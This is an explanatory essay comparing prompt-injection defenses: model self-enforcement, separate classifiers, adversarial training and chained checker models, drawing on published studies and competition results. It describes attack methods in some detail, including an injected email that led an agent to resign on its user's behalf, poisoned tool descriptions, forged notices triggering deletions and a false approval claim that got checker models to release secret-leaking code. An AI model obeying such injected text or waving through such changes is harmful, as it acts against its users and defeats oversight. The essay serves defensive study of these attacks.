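Neither flaw was in the code that decides which traffic to let through. The same was true of a later campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers used management interfaces open to the internet to take control of 24 Palo Alto firewalls and a server that managed firewalls. A firewall is also a computer, with login pages and administration tools that outsiders can sometimes reach, so putting the defense on a separate machine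 gives attackers another machine to break into.

### Defects and intended functions

Security products therefore fail Anderson's tamperproof requirement too, so comparing a persuadable model with an incorruptible filter would be unfair. Models and security products still differ in what an attacker needs to find. Symantec's unpacker was meant to produce an unpacked copy of a program, not to let that program's author overwrite the kernel's memory. Programmers could find the code that relied on the wrong size and correct it. The fix removed nothing users needed, because no legitimate file needs to overflow a block of memory. Owners could also check that they had a fix. No file can exploit the 2017 flaw in version 1.1.13704.0 or later of Microsoft's engine.

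A model that follows an injected request is reading language and acting on it, as its developers built it to do, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the alternative. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. When the attacker finds a new class of injection that works, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it and looks for ways to improve the safeguards around the model. As of December 2025, the company had recently released an agent trained this way.

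OpenAI concedes that firm guarantees are difficult and that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Retraining a model doesn't give users a version number at which a given kind of message becomes harmless.

The difference is smaller for whole classes of flaw than for single flaws. Ormandy called unpackers and emulators (which imitate a computer so a scanner can observe a program) a continuing source of vulnerabilities, and the trouble with Microsoft's engine in 2026 suggests that scanners will keep needing repairs. But sandboxing can limit the harm from undiscovered flaws. It suits an unpacker well because the unpacker only has to return data, and a small separate component can delete the file if necessary. An email assistant is harder to confine because its user wants it to act on what it has read.

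### Missing an attack and carrying it out

A scanner can fail by missing a malicious file or by falling under an attacker's control, and these failures have little to do with each other. A missed file gains no new power, since someone still has to open it and the operating system still limits what it can do. A takeover requires a defect in the scanner, and whether the scanner would have flagged the file hardly matters. Ormandy's test file attacked the unpacker while the scanner was still preparing the program for inspection, so better detection would not have helped.

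In an agent, a single misjudgment can be a failure of both the defense and the target. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. The agent's mistake about whose instructions to follow was enough for the attack to work, so the attacker didn't have to corrupt the agent's memory or wait for anybody to open an attachment.

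A scanner that merely misjudges a file can do no more than its normal responses allow, though these can do harm, for example when it deletes a file that somebody needs. An agent that misjudges an instruction may take any action that the attacker suggests and its tools permit. Not every misjudgment by an agent does harm. A model without tools can only produce bad text, and OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as completing a purchase.

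### The clerk as a comparison

People also read messages and act on them, so a human worker may be a better comparison than a firewall. A door guard is still too much like a filter, because a guard who believes a false story only lets somebody in, while a clerk may pay out money.

OpenAI has adopted this kind of comparison. Its December 2025 post *Understanding prompt injections* likens prompt injection to online scams and defines it as a form of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) that is specific to conversational AI. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) develops the idea furthest and reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly look like social engineering.

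OpenAI gives the example of an email that outside researchers reported to it in 2025. The email was written as a follow-up about a reorganization, mixed its harmful request with routine office tasks and claimed that the assistant already had authorization. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. According to OpenAI, classifiers placed in front of an agent don't usually catch attacks this well developed, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed to recognize it.

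The post then describes a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some deception to succeed, so the payment system caps refunds and other software flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI concludes that developers should limit what a manipulated agent can do, because agents won't detect every manipulation.

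This is good advice. The comparison also explains what the firewall comparison doesn't, such as why attackers supply reasons and false context, and why training helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

The technology news site The Decoder objects that users can learn to recognize social engineering, whereas only OpenAI can fix prompt injection. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that agents may fall for scams because people do. The December post partly supports this objection by advising users to limit the agent's access to logged-in accounts, check its confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow instructions. The objection applies less to the March post, because developers have to build most of the limits it recommends.

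### Rehearsal against identical copies

The comparison with a clerk is weak when an attacker can try again. A con artist who calls a company gets only a few attempts before somebody becomes suspicious and warns the others, and the next clerk may not fall for the same story.

OpenAI's automated attacker has a much easier task. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before committing to a final version. OpenAI hopes this access will help it find attacks before outsiders, who don't see the agent's reasoning. But anybody with an account can plant messages in their own inbox and watch what the agent does. Unless the product stores something from those sessions, the agent has no memory of earlier attempts. OpenAI rolled out the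 retrained agent to all Atlas users, so an injection that works in an outsider's own account has a good chance of working in a victim's.

OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model could resist social engineering better than a person, although it adds that this may not always be feasible or affordable. Even a very resistant model has to withstand many attempts. If an injection works with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

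1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An injection that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. One that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding in at least one of 300 inboxes. These figures are rough, because attempts against copies of one model are not fully independent. The same calculation applies to phishing aimed at people, but a phisher cannot perfect a message in private on an exact copy of the recipient.

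Antivirus is the better comparison here because a malware author can install a scanner and privately test files until one gets through. Symantec's shared engine exposed its whole product line to the same flaws, and the 2026 intruders broke into a second firewall the same way they had broken into the first. Identical copies also help defenders. Microsoft could repair most machines within two days, and OpenAI could give every Atlas user the retrained agent faster than any employer can train its staff. But while Microsoft's update closed the 2017 flaw permanently, an attacker can start testing new attacks on the retrained agent.

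## How well does a model defend itself, compared with a separate filter?

Retraining an agent can make a working attack much harder to find, though attackers can still look for new ones. An agent reading an email also has the user's request in its input, so it can judge whether an instruction in the email fits what the user asked for. A separate filter that reads only the email has to judge the instruction without knowing the task.

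### Judging an instruction against the task

This advantage matters most when an attack looks like ordinary office procedure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that many successful attacks contain nothing obviously harmful and show no clear intention to override the user. A detector that reads such text out of context can't flag it without also flagging a lot of legitimate mail. If the user only asked the agent to move a meeting, the agent has better grounds to suspect text that calls for deleting a file.

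In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in tool descriptions, the short texts that describe what each of an agent's tools does and how to use it. In a minority of cases, mainly with Anthropic's Claude models, the model noted in its written reasoning that a description called for something irrelevant to the user's request, such as collecting a login key, and refused to use the tool. Some Claude and DeepSeek models carried out the attack, noticed that the result contradicted the user's goal, and tried to undo the damage, which can help with a deleted file but not with an email that has already been sent.

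Most of the time, however, the models followed the instructions in the poisoned descriptions. Across eight models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, the average attack success rate ranged from 72% to nearly 100%. Attacks succeeded more often when the description belonged to a tool the agent already had (95%) than when it came with a new one (83%). The attacks may work partly because tool descriptions normally reach the model alongside the developer's instructions, at the top of the instruction hierarchy. Training a model to distrust emails and web pages does little to make it distrust the descriptions of its own tools.

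### Results from a public competition

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested 13 models in a public competition. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with government AI institutes from the UK and US and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and left one slot in an email, file or web page for the attacker's text. The 464 participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to bring about. They could also revise their text after seeing the agent's response. The attacks were therefore adaptive, and the attackers had more information than most outsiders would have.

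The participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. The attack success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness, so general capability explains little of this gap. Differences in training are a more likely explanation, and if so, training models to resist attacks is worthwhile.

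The percentages depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try out an attack many times before submitting it for judging, and the 3.2% includes those trial runs. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. The figures also combine beginners with a few skilled participants who produced a disproportionate share of the results, so an expert would probably do better than the average. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off.

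All of these models date from 2025. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Training against an attacker that also learns

OpenAI has since trained a model against a much stronger automated attacker than the one it used for Atlas. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a process in which an attacking model and several defending models improve together. Each round has a task, a place where an outsider's text could enter (such as a single search result), and a goal for the attacker (such as leaking a password). As in the Atlas work, the attacker tests and revises its text before submitting a final version. Automated checks reject any attack that a real outsider could not have carried out. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender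 earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. A defender rewarded only for resisting could do well by refusing everything.

This may work better than training on a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier research on image classifiers, in which models trained on ready-made attacks soon failed against new ones. Training produced meaningful robustness only when it kept searching for better attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it had used.

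OpenAI says GPT-5.6, which it trained against GPT-Red, is its most robust model to date against prompt injection, but that robustness "remains far from solved". The company had used weaker versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2, yet GPT-Red found working attacks against all the GPT-5 models before GPT-5.6. In one attack, GPT-Red wrote a search result that imitated the target model's own reasoning, and the target treated it as something it had already worked out. Training against weaker attackers therefore gave incomplete protection against a stronger one, and a stronger successor to GPT-Red may well find attacks that work on GPT-5.6.

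Resistance can also make a model less useful. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, addressed this problem in a small Llama model with five instruction ranks, numbered from 0 for the platform's rules to 4 for tool outputs. Like SecAlign, their method trains the model to prefer one answer over another, but it demands a wider margin between the two when the violation is more serious. If rank *i* should win a conflict with rank *j*, the margin is

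0.3 × (*j* − *i*) × (4 − *i*).

A tool output that overrides the platform's rules gets a margin of 4.8, while one that overrides the user's message gets 0.3. The model trained with these margins respected the ranking better than one trained with the same margin for every violation, and it wrongly refused harmless requests half as often. An attack success rate is therefore of little use for judging a defense without a refusal rate.

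### Twelve defenses before and after adaptation

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers had usually obtained such figures by replaying a fixed set of known attacks or by running a general search algorithm not tailored to the defense. The new tests gave the attacker ample computing power and let it refine its attacks by scoring candidate texts against the defended model and using the promising ones to produce the next batch.

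The team did this in four ways. The first used the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and the third had a language model rewrite the best candidates from each batch. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 people. For each defense, the team chose the automated method it expected to work best.

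| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO (against jailbreaks) | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
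| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a detector model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

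The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Each defense was tested roughly as in its original paper, so the table doesn't rank them against each other. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants between them succeeded on every scenario. Zhan, Fang and colleagues obtained a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassing each of eight defenses more than half the time.

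Separate detectors and trained models both did badly in these tests, so the results give no general reason to prefer either. They do show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is almost worthless as evidence that a defense works. The results are less informative about GPT-5.6, because none of the three trained defenses had faced an attacker that kept learning on anything like GPT-Red's scale.

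MetaSecAlign's 96% and Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% also measure different things. The 96% comes from attacks that a search had already refined through many failed attempts, while the 0.5% includes the failed attempts in its count.

### Repeated attempts

If each of *n* independent attempts has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker with a 1% success rate therefore has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. The chance would be 39% for a hundred attempts at Claude Opus 4.5's competition rate and 59% for ten attempts at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate.

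However, attempts are often not independent. Suppose that 1% of attack texts always work on a model and the rest never do. Sending a hundred different texts gives the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, but sending one text a hundred times still gives only a 1% chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to this in Leong's trials with forged notices. Its results depended almost entirely on the wording of the notice, and repeating the same notice nearly always led to the same outcome. For GPT-5-nano, the wording made no measurable difference to how consistent the outcomes were.

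Targets vary as well. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran attacks on 13 agent tasks using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. With a protective rule in the prompt, the most effective type of attack succeeded 77% of the time. Applying the formula to that average gives 99% after three attempts and nearly 100% after ten. When they calculated the chances separately for each task and then averaged them, they got 83% and 85%, because the attack almost never succeeded on a few tasks. These estimates are rough with so few tasks, but they show that using an average success rate can overstate the chance of success after repeated attempts.

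An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. The GPT-Red paper compared two attackers with the same number of queries, one making independent attempts and the other revising its text after each response. The one that revised succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

In the public competition, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which shows that attackers were not running out of ideas by the end. But the totals combine hundreds of people who switched freely between models and scenarios, so they don't show whether one person's hundredth attempt at a single target was any more likely to work than the first.

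### Classifiers in front of the model

Separate filters can be far worse at recognizing attacks than the models they protect. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) tested two widely available injection classifiers on 284 attack prompts and 177 harmless ones in English, Kurdish and Arabic.

| | English | Kurdish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ProtectAI DeBERTa v2** | | | |
| Attacks flagged | 44.6% | 97.6% | 74.4% |
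| Harmless prompts flagged | 2.1% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| **Meta Prompt-Guard-2** | | | |
| Attacks flagged | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI's classifier flags almost all Kurdish and Arabic text, harmless or not, so its output doesn't help distinguish attacks from harmless text in those languages. Prompt-Guard-2 flags almost nothing, including attacks, which is why it has almost no false alarms.

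Rassul and Rashid also ran attacks in these languages, and in a mixture of English and Kurdish, against four agents with no added defense. The attacks succeeded 10% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 7% against DeepSeek-V3, 2% against Llama 3.3 and never against GPT-5-mini. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because an attack also fails when a model misunderstands it, whereas a classifier has to recognize an attack to stop it. The researchers also used fixed attacks that they wrote themselves. Even so, Prompt-Guard-2 would have added almost no protection.

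The difference in size may explain much of this. Prompt-Guard-2 has 86 million parameters, and Llama 3.3 has about 800 times as many. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 separate guards, ranging from small open models to some of the most capable available. These guards receive the user's request and the agent's earlier steps, then approve or block each tool call. The researchers translated only the user's request. One guard with 9 billion parameters caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks when the request was in Amharic. Some mid-sized guards blocked more harmless steps instead, while the error rates of the most capable guards changed by at most about one point.

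This study also qualifies the argument that only the agent can judge whether an instruction fits the task. Developers can give a separate guard the same context, and a capable guard may need less of it than expected. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons whether or not it received the user's request. It may have inferred the task from the agent's earlier steps, since the record of those steps repeated most of the request's important words in about 60% of cases. But such a capable guard costs more to run than a small classifier and may miss the same attacks as the agent.

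Liu and colleagues tested their poisoned tool descriptions against a filter based on Llama Guard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. With the filter added, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell only from 99.7% to 84.4%, and the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98.0% to 99.8%. The researchers' explanation is that the attack presents a harmful action as something the tool needs in order to work, so the filter has nothing openly malicious to detect.

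They also suggest that the guard interfered with Gemini's own tendency to refuse. The evidence for this is thin, because the original test had 160 runs per model, so a rise of 1.8 percentage points is only about three runs. The guard clearly did not help Gemini, but it may not have done any harm.

Aljumaily and colleagues got a much better result by prompting a second copy of the agent's own model to detect attacks and also marking the untrusted text. With Qwen2.5-7B, none of 156 attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed all 78 of its ordinary test runs. Without the detector, 40% of attacks had succeeded despite the marking and a protective rule. With a version of the model about a fifth of the size, the detector reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 10%, but the share of ordinary runs the agent completed also fell from 54% to 37%. None of these attacks adapted to the defense,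 and given the results of Nasr and colleagues, we can't assume that the detector would still stop every attack if the attacker adapted to it.

### How scoring changes the result

A simpler experiment tested the smaller of those two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with and without a rule in the prompt telling it to resist injected instructions. It followed the attacker in 20 of 144 trials without the rule and 18 of 144 with it. That difference is well within chance, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. When Aljumaily and colleagues tested a protective rule on the full set of agent tasks, it again made no clear difference to the small model, but the 7-billion-parameter model followed 55% of attacks with the rule, down from 86% without it.

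The small model's results varied just as much between tests. Without any defense, it followed the attacker 14% of the time in the simple trial and 67% in the full agent tasks. Within the simple trial, one style of attack worked half the time and another only 4% of the time. Two other styles had success rates close to zero, but only 50% to 58% of the model's outputs had the form of a tool call. In a simple count of successful attacks, a model that fails to produce a usable command looks the same as one that resisted.

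Leong found an even larger effect by scoring the same trials in three ways. Leong placed 50 differently worded forged notices in the memory of 29 models, along with a record telling each model to preserve a project folder. Before collecting the data, Leong decided to count an attack as successful only if the model's delete command named that folder. By this rule, the average success rate was 1.21%. But many models had named the parent folder instead, and deleting a folder normally deletes everything inside it. The rate rose to 12.9% when Leong also counted those commands, and to 20.2% when Leong counted every delete command.

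| What counts as a success | Average rate | Models above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The command names the protected folder | 1.21% | 4 of 29 |
| The command would also remove the protected folder | 12.9% | 13 of 29 |
| Any delete command | 20.2% | 16 of 29 |

Leong reported only the lowest figure in an earlier version of the paper and later corrected it. The middle figure comes closest to what the owner of the files would care about. But Leong chose the rule behind it after seeing the data, and the file system was simulated, so nobody observed any actual loss. Still, it is hard to argue that the disputed commands were harmless. Two other models read 1,647 of the trials that the original rule had counted as safe even though the command named a parent folder. In 94% of them, both models judged that the agent had reported deleting the workspace, a parent folder or all the files.

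The public competition also didn't count some harmful actions as successful attacks. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In those scenarios, an agent that leaked a file and then told the user would have counted as resisting the attack. Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore have taken the harmful action in more than 0.5% of attempts.

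## Why do defenses built on the same model fail together?

A second check should lower the attack success rate, whatever that rate is for the model alone. The size of the reduction depends on error correlation, the degree to which the two defenses fail on the same inputs.

With a separate filter in front of the email assistant, the inbox leaks only if the filter misses the hostile message and the model obeys it. Under self-enforcement, the model's failure alone is enough, so there is no second probability to multiply by. An attack that takes several tool calls gives the model several chances to stop, but the same model makes each decision with the attacker's text still in its input.

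### The arithmetic of two defenses

Let *p* be the share of attacks that the filter misses and *q* the share that the model obeys. If the two failures are unrelated, a share *pq* of attacks defeats both defenses. If the failures have a correlation of *ρ*, the share is

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

This is the ordinary definition of correlation, rearranged for two events that either happen or don't. A positive *ρ* means attacks that get past the filter are more likely than others to work on the model.

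The table uses invented rates, with a filter that misses 5% of attacks and a model that obeys 4%.

| Correlation *ρ* | Attacks that defeat both | Share of the model's failures that the filter prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 42% |
| 0.89 | 4.0% | 0% |

The last row shows the worst case. Two defenses can't fail together more often than the better one fails, so *ρ* cannot exceed 0.89 at these rates. There, the filter still catches 95% of attacks, but it misses every attack that the model obeys, so adding it prevents no breaches. Even a correlation of 0.1, usually considered weak, triples the number of breaches compared with independent failures.

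A less accurate filter can therefore be the better choice. If a filter misses 30% of attacks but its failures are independent of the model's, 1.2% of attacks get past both, about half as many as with the more accurate filter at a correlation of 0.5. A filter especially good at catching the attacks this model obeys would do better still, because its failures would be negatively correlated with the model's.

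### Searching for the overlap

These percentages describe attacks drawn at random, but attackers can choose what they send. At the same rates, out of 100,000 candidate texts, the filter would miss 5,000 and the model would obey 4,000. If the failures are independent, 200 texts would defeat both. A test on a random sample would show a success rate of about 0.2%, but an attacker who finds one of the 200 can reuse it against every inbox with the same filter and model.

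An attacker guessing blindly needs 500 attempts on average when the defenses fail independently, but only 43 when the correlation between their failures is 0.5. An adaptive attacker needs fewer, since they can use each response to choose the next attempt.

An attacker's search also changes the miss rates. Once the attacker finds a style of writing that always gets past the filter, the filter's miss rate for that attacker is 100%, and only the model's own resistance remains. A correlation measured on a fixed set of attacks is therefore too optimistic, because it shows how many texts defeat both defenses when an attacker needs only one.

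### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers relied on the multiplication of failure rates long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 had two programs for controlling the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. The method should make a system very reliable if the versions fail independently.

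Knight and Leveson tested that condition in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

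Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when you would expect only about 126 such tests from their individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were far worse than that average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those tests. Their correlation was 0.59, the highest possible for two programs with those failure rates. Other pairs were close to independent. The least reliable program, number 22, shared 15 failures with program 6, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

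The programs failed together more because of the problem itself than because of any contact between the students. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student checked only whether the angle formed by the points was zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

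Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They did not claim that N-version programming is useless, only that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Some of its proponents disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rate is extremely low, nobody can run enough tests to establish that the versions fail independently. The same problem applies to any pair of defenses.

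### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers train language models on overlapping text with similar methods, so one would expect their errors to overlap at least as much as those students' did. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

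Using models from different companies reduced the agreement only slightly. On the first leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on about 2 percentage points more of their shared errors than other pairs did. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The corrected measure is

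(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The similarity measure is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 when they agree completely. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. Across 130 models, more accurate models were more similar to other developers' models of comparable accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

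Both teams also studied how models grade each other without an answer key. Kim and colleagues found that the grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version. All nine graders favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A model that checks an agent's actions may likewise approve a mistake because it would have made the same one.

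More recent models seem no more varied. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

That last figure suggests that voting is a poor way to combine security checks. If any one checker can veto an action, an attack has to defeat all of them, and on this test all 15 models were wrong together only 1.6% of the time. However, false alarms also add up under a veto, so 15 checkers that each wrongly block 2% of harmless actions could together block up to 30% of them.

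None of these results gives a value of *ρ* for prompt injection. They come from quizzes, where nobody was trying to deceive the models, and the agreement figures from Kim and colleagues cover only questions that both models got wrong. An injection filter and an agent also perform different tasks, which may make their errors less alike. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that the errors are independent, especially when a developer picks the most capable model available as the checker.

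### Five models from three companies

*They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (Sidot, 2026), from the security vendor Senthex, tested a chain of language models against an actual attack. The test simulated a software company in which five agents turn outside requests into working code. The first model sorts the requests, the second writes the code, the third scans it for security problems, the fourth reviews it, and the fifth approves and releases it. The models came from three providers, with a different provider for each of the three checking models.

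The attacker controlled only one outside request, which asked for a monitoring feature whose code would send the system's secrets to the attacker. A crude version made only that request, while a tailored version also falsely claimed that the company had already approved the change. Sidot ran the chain 280 times with invented secrets and counted the attack as successful when the released code would have sent them out.

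With the scanner in place, the crude request succeeded in 2 of 40 runs and the tailored one in 4 of 40. Without the scanner, the tailored request succeeded in 35% of runs in one version of the test and 55% (11 of 20) in the other. The versions differed in whether each checking model's prompt called it the only security check or one of several. Sidot also reports how often each model blocked the change for the crude request with the scanner in place.

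| Checking model | Described as the only check | Described as one of several |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 41% | 30% |
| Reviewer (GPT-4o) | 15% | 10% |
| Approver (Mistral Large) | 7% | 3% |

People are less likely to act when they think others will, and the results in the table may show the same tendency. But the differences are small and could be due to chance, even with about 60 runs in each column.

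Checks this weak would add little even if they failed independently. Three independent checkers that block 30%, 10% and 3% of malicious changes would still let 61% through. But the attack succeeded in only 4 of 60 runs in each column, so something else must have stopped most of the attempts. The most likely explanation is the model that wrote the code, which sometimes left the secrets out.

The tailored request weakened the best of the three checks. The scanner blocked only about 20% of the resulting changes. The checking models' notes show that they detected the code sending out secrets but let it through because of the supposed approval. A separate pattern-based detector flagged none of 40 changes, because nothing in the code's form was unusual.

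The study doesn't report how often the checking models failed in the same run, so the correlation between their failures can't be calculated. But it suggests that shared input, as well as shared training, can make models fail together. The same false claim influenced models from different companies because they all read it, and switching to another company's checker doesn't prevent that.

The scanner in Sidot's tests blocked a fifth of malicious changes, which should have cut the attack's success rate by about a fifth, but the rate fell by much more. Sidot suggests that the scanner's objections led the coding model to remove the secrets. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there was only one scenario, with 20 runs in each condition. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were also about two years old at the time of the tests.

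When Sidot asked the scanner to explain what it had checked, its blocking rate rose from 20% to 44% in the runs where it was described as the only check, but did not rise in the others.

### How separate is the checker?

Common arrangements differ in whether the checker uses the same model as the agent and whether it also reads the attacker's text.

| Checker | Uses the agent's model | Reads the attacker's text |
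|---|---|---|
| The agent, in the same call | Yes | Yes |
| A second copy of the model, in a fresh context | Yes | Yes |
| A different large model | No | Yes |
| A small classifier | No | Yes |
| A model that reads only the user's request and the proposed action | Sometimes | Only what the action repeats |

Defense and target are least separate when an agent checks a request and then acts on it in the same call. In Leong's trials with forged notices, GPT-4.1-mini's stated suspicion and its actions changed together.

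A second copy of the model in a fresh context has a different task, so it may make somewhat different errors. Text that gets an assistant to forward mail won't necessarily get a judge to call that text harmless. This may be why the detector that Aljumaily and colleagues built from a second copy of the agent's model did so well against fixed attacks. But both copies have the same parameters and read the same words. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025), a report from the security company HiddenLayer, showed that one input could defeat both a model and a judge built on the same kind of model. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks also usually defeated MELON, which relies on a second run of the same agent.

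Using a different large model as the defense avoids shared parameters, but that was not enough in Sidot's pipeline. A small classifier's errors may be less correlated with the agent's because the two models are less alike, but the classifier is less able to interpret its input.

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) measures what such a check contributes. The defense uses a small model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares every sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocks the text if the closest match scores at least 0.60, where identical sentences score 1. If the score is slightly lower, it cuts the text to its first two sentences. The agent's model plays no part in the comparison, so the same text always gets the same verdict.

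On two small open-weight models, the check reduced the success rate of injections in the user's message from 80% to 3% and from 77% to 10%. It had almost no effect on reworded attacks, which succeeded 63% and 57% of the time without the check and 60% and 57% with it. Their wording was far enough from the 20 phrases to pass the filter, and the agents still followed many of them. A classifier this simple fails on different inputs than the agent does, but those inputs are easy to find.

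The team also recorded which layer stopped each of 90 attacks hidden in tool outputs and stored memories. GPT-5 ran behind a filter from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and the other two models did not.

| Agent model | ChannelGuard | Stopped by ChannelGuard | Stopped by Azure's filter | Resisted by the model | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Off | – | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | On | 32 | 22 | 36 | 0 |
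| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | – | – | 90 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 90 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | – | – | 84 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | On | 90 | – | 0 | 0 |

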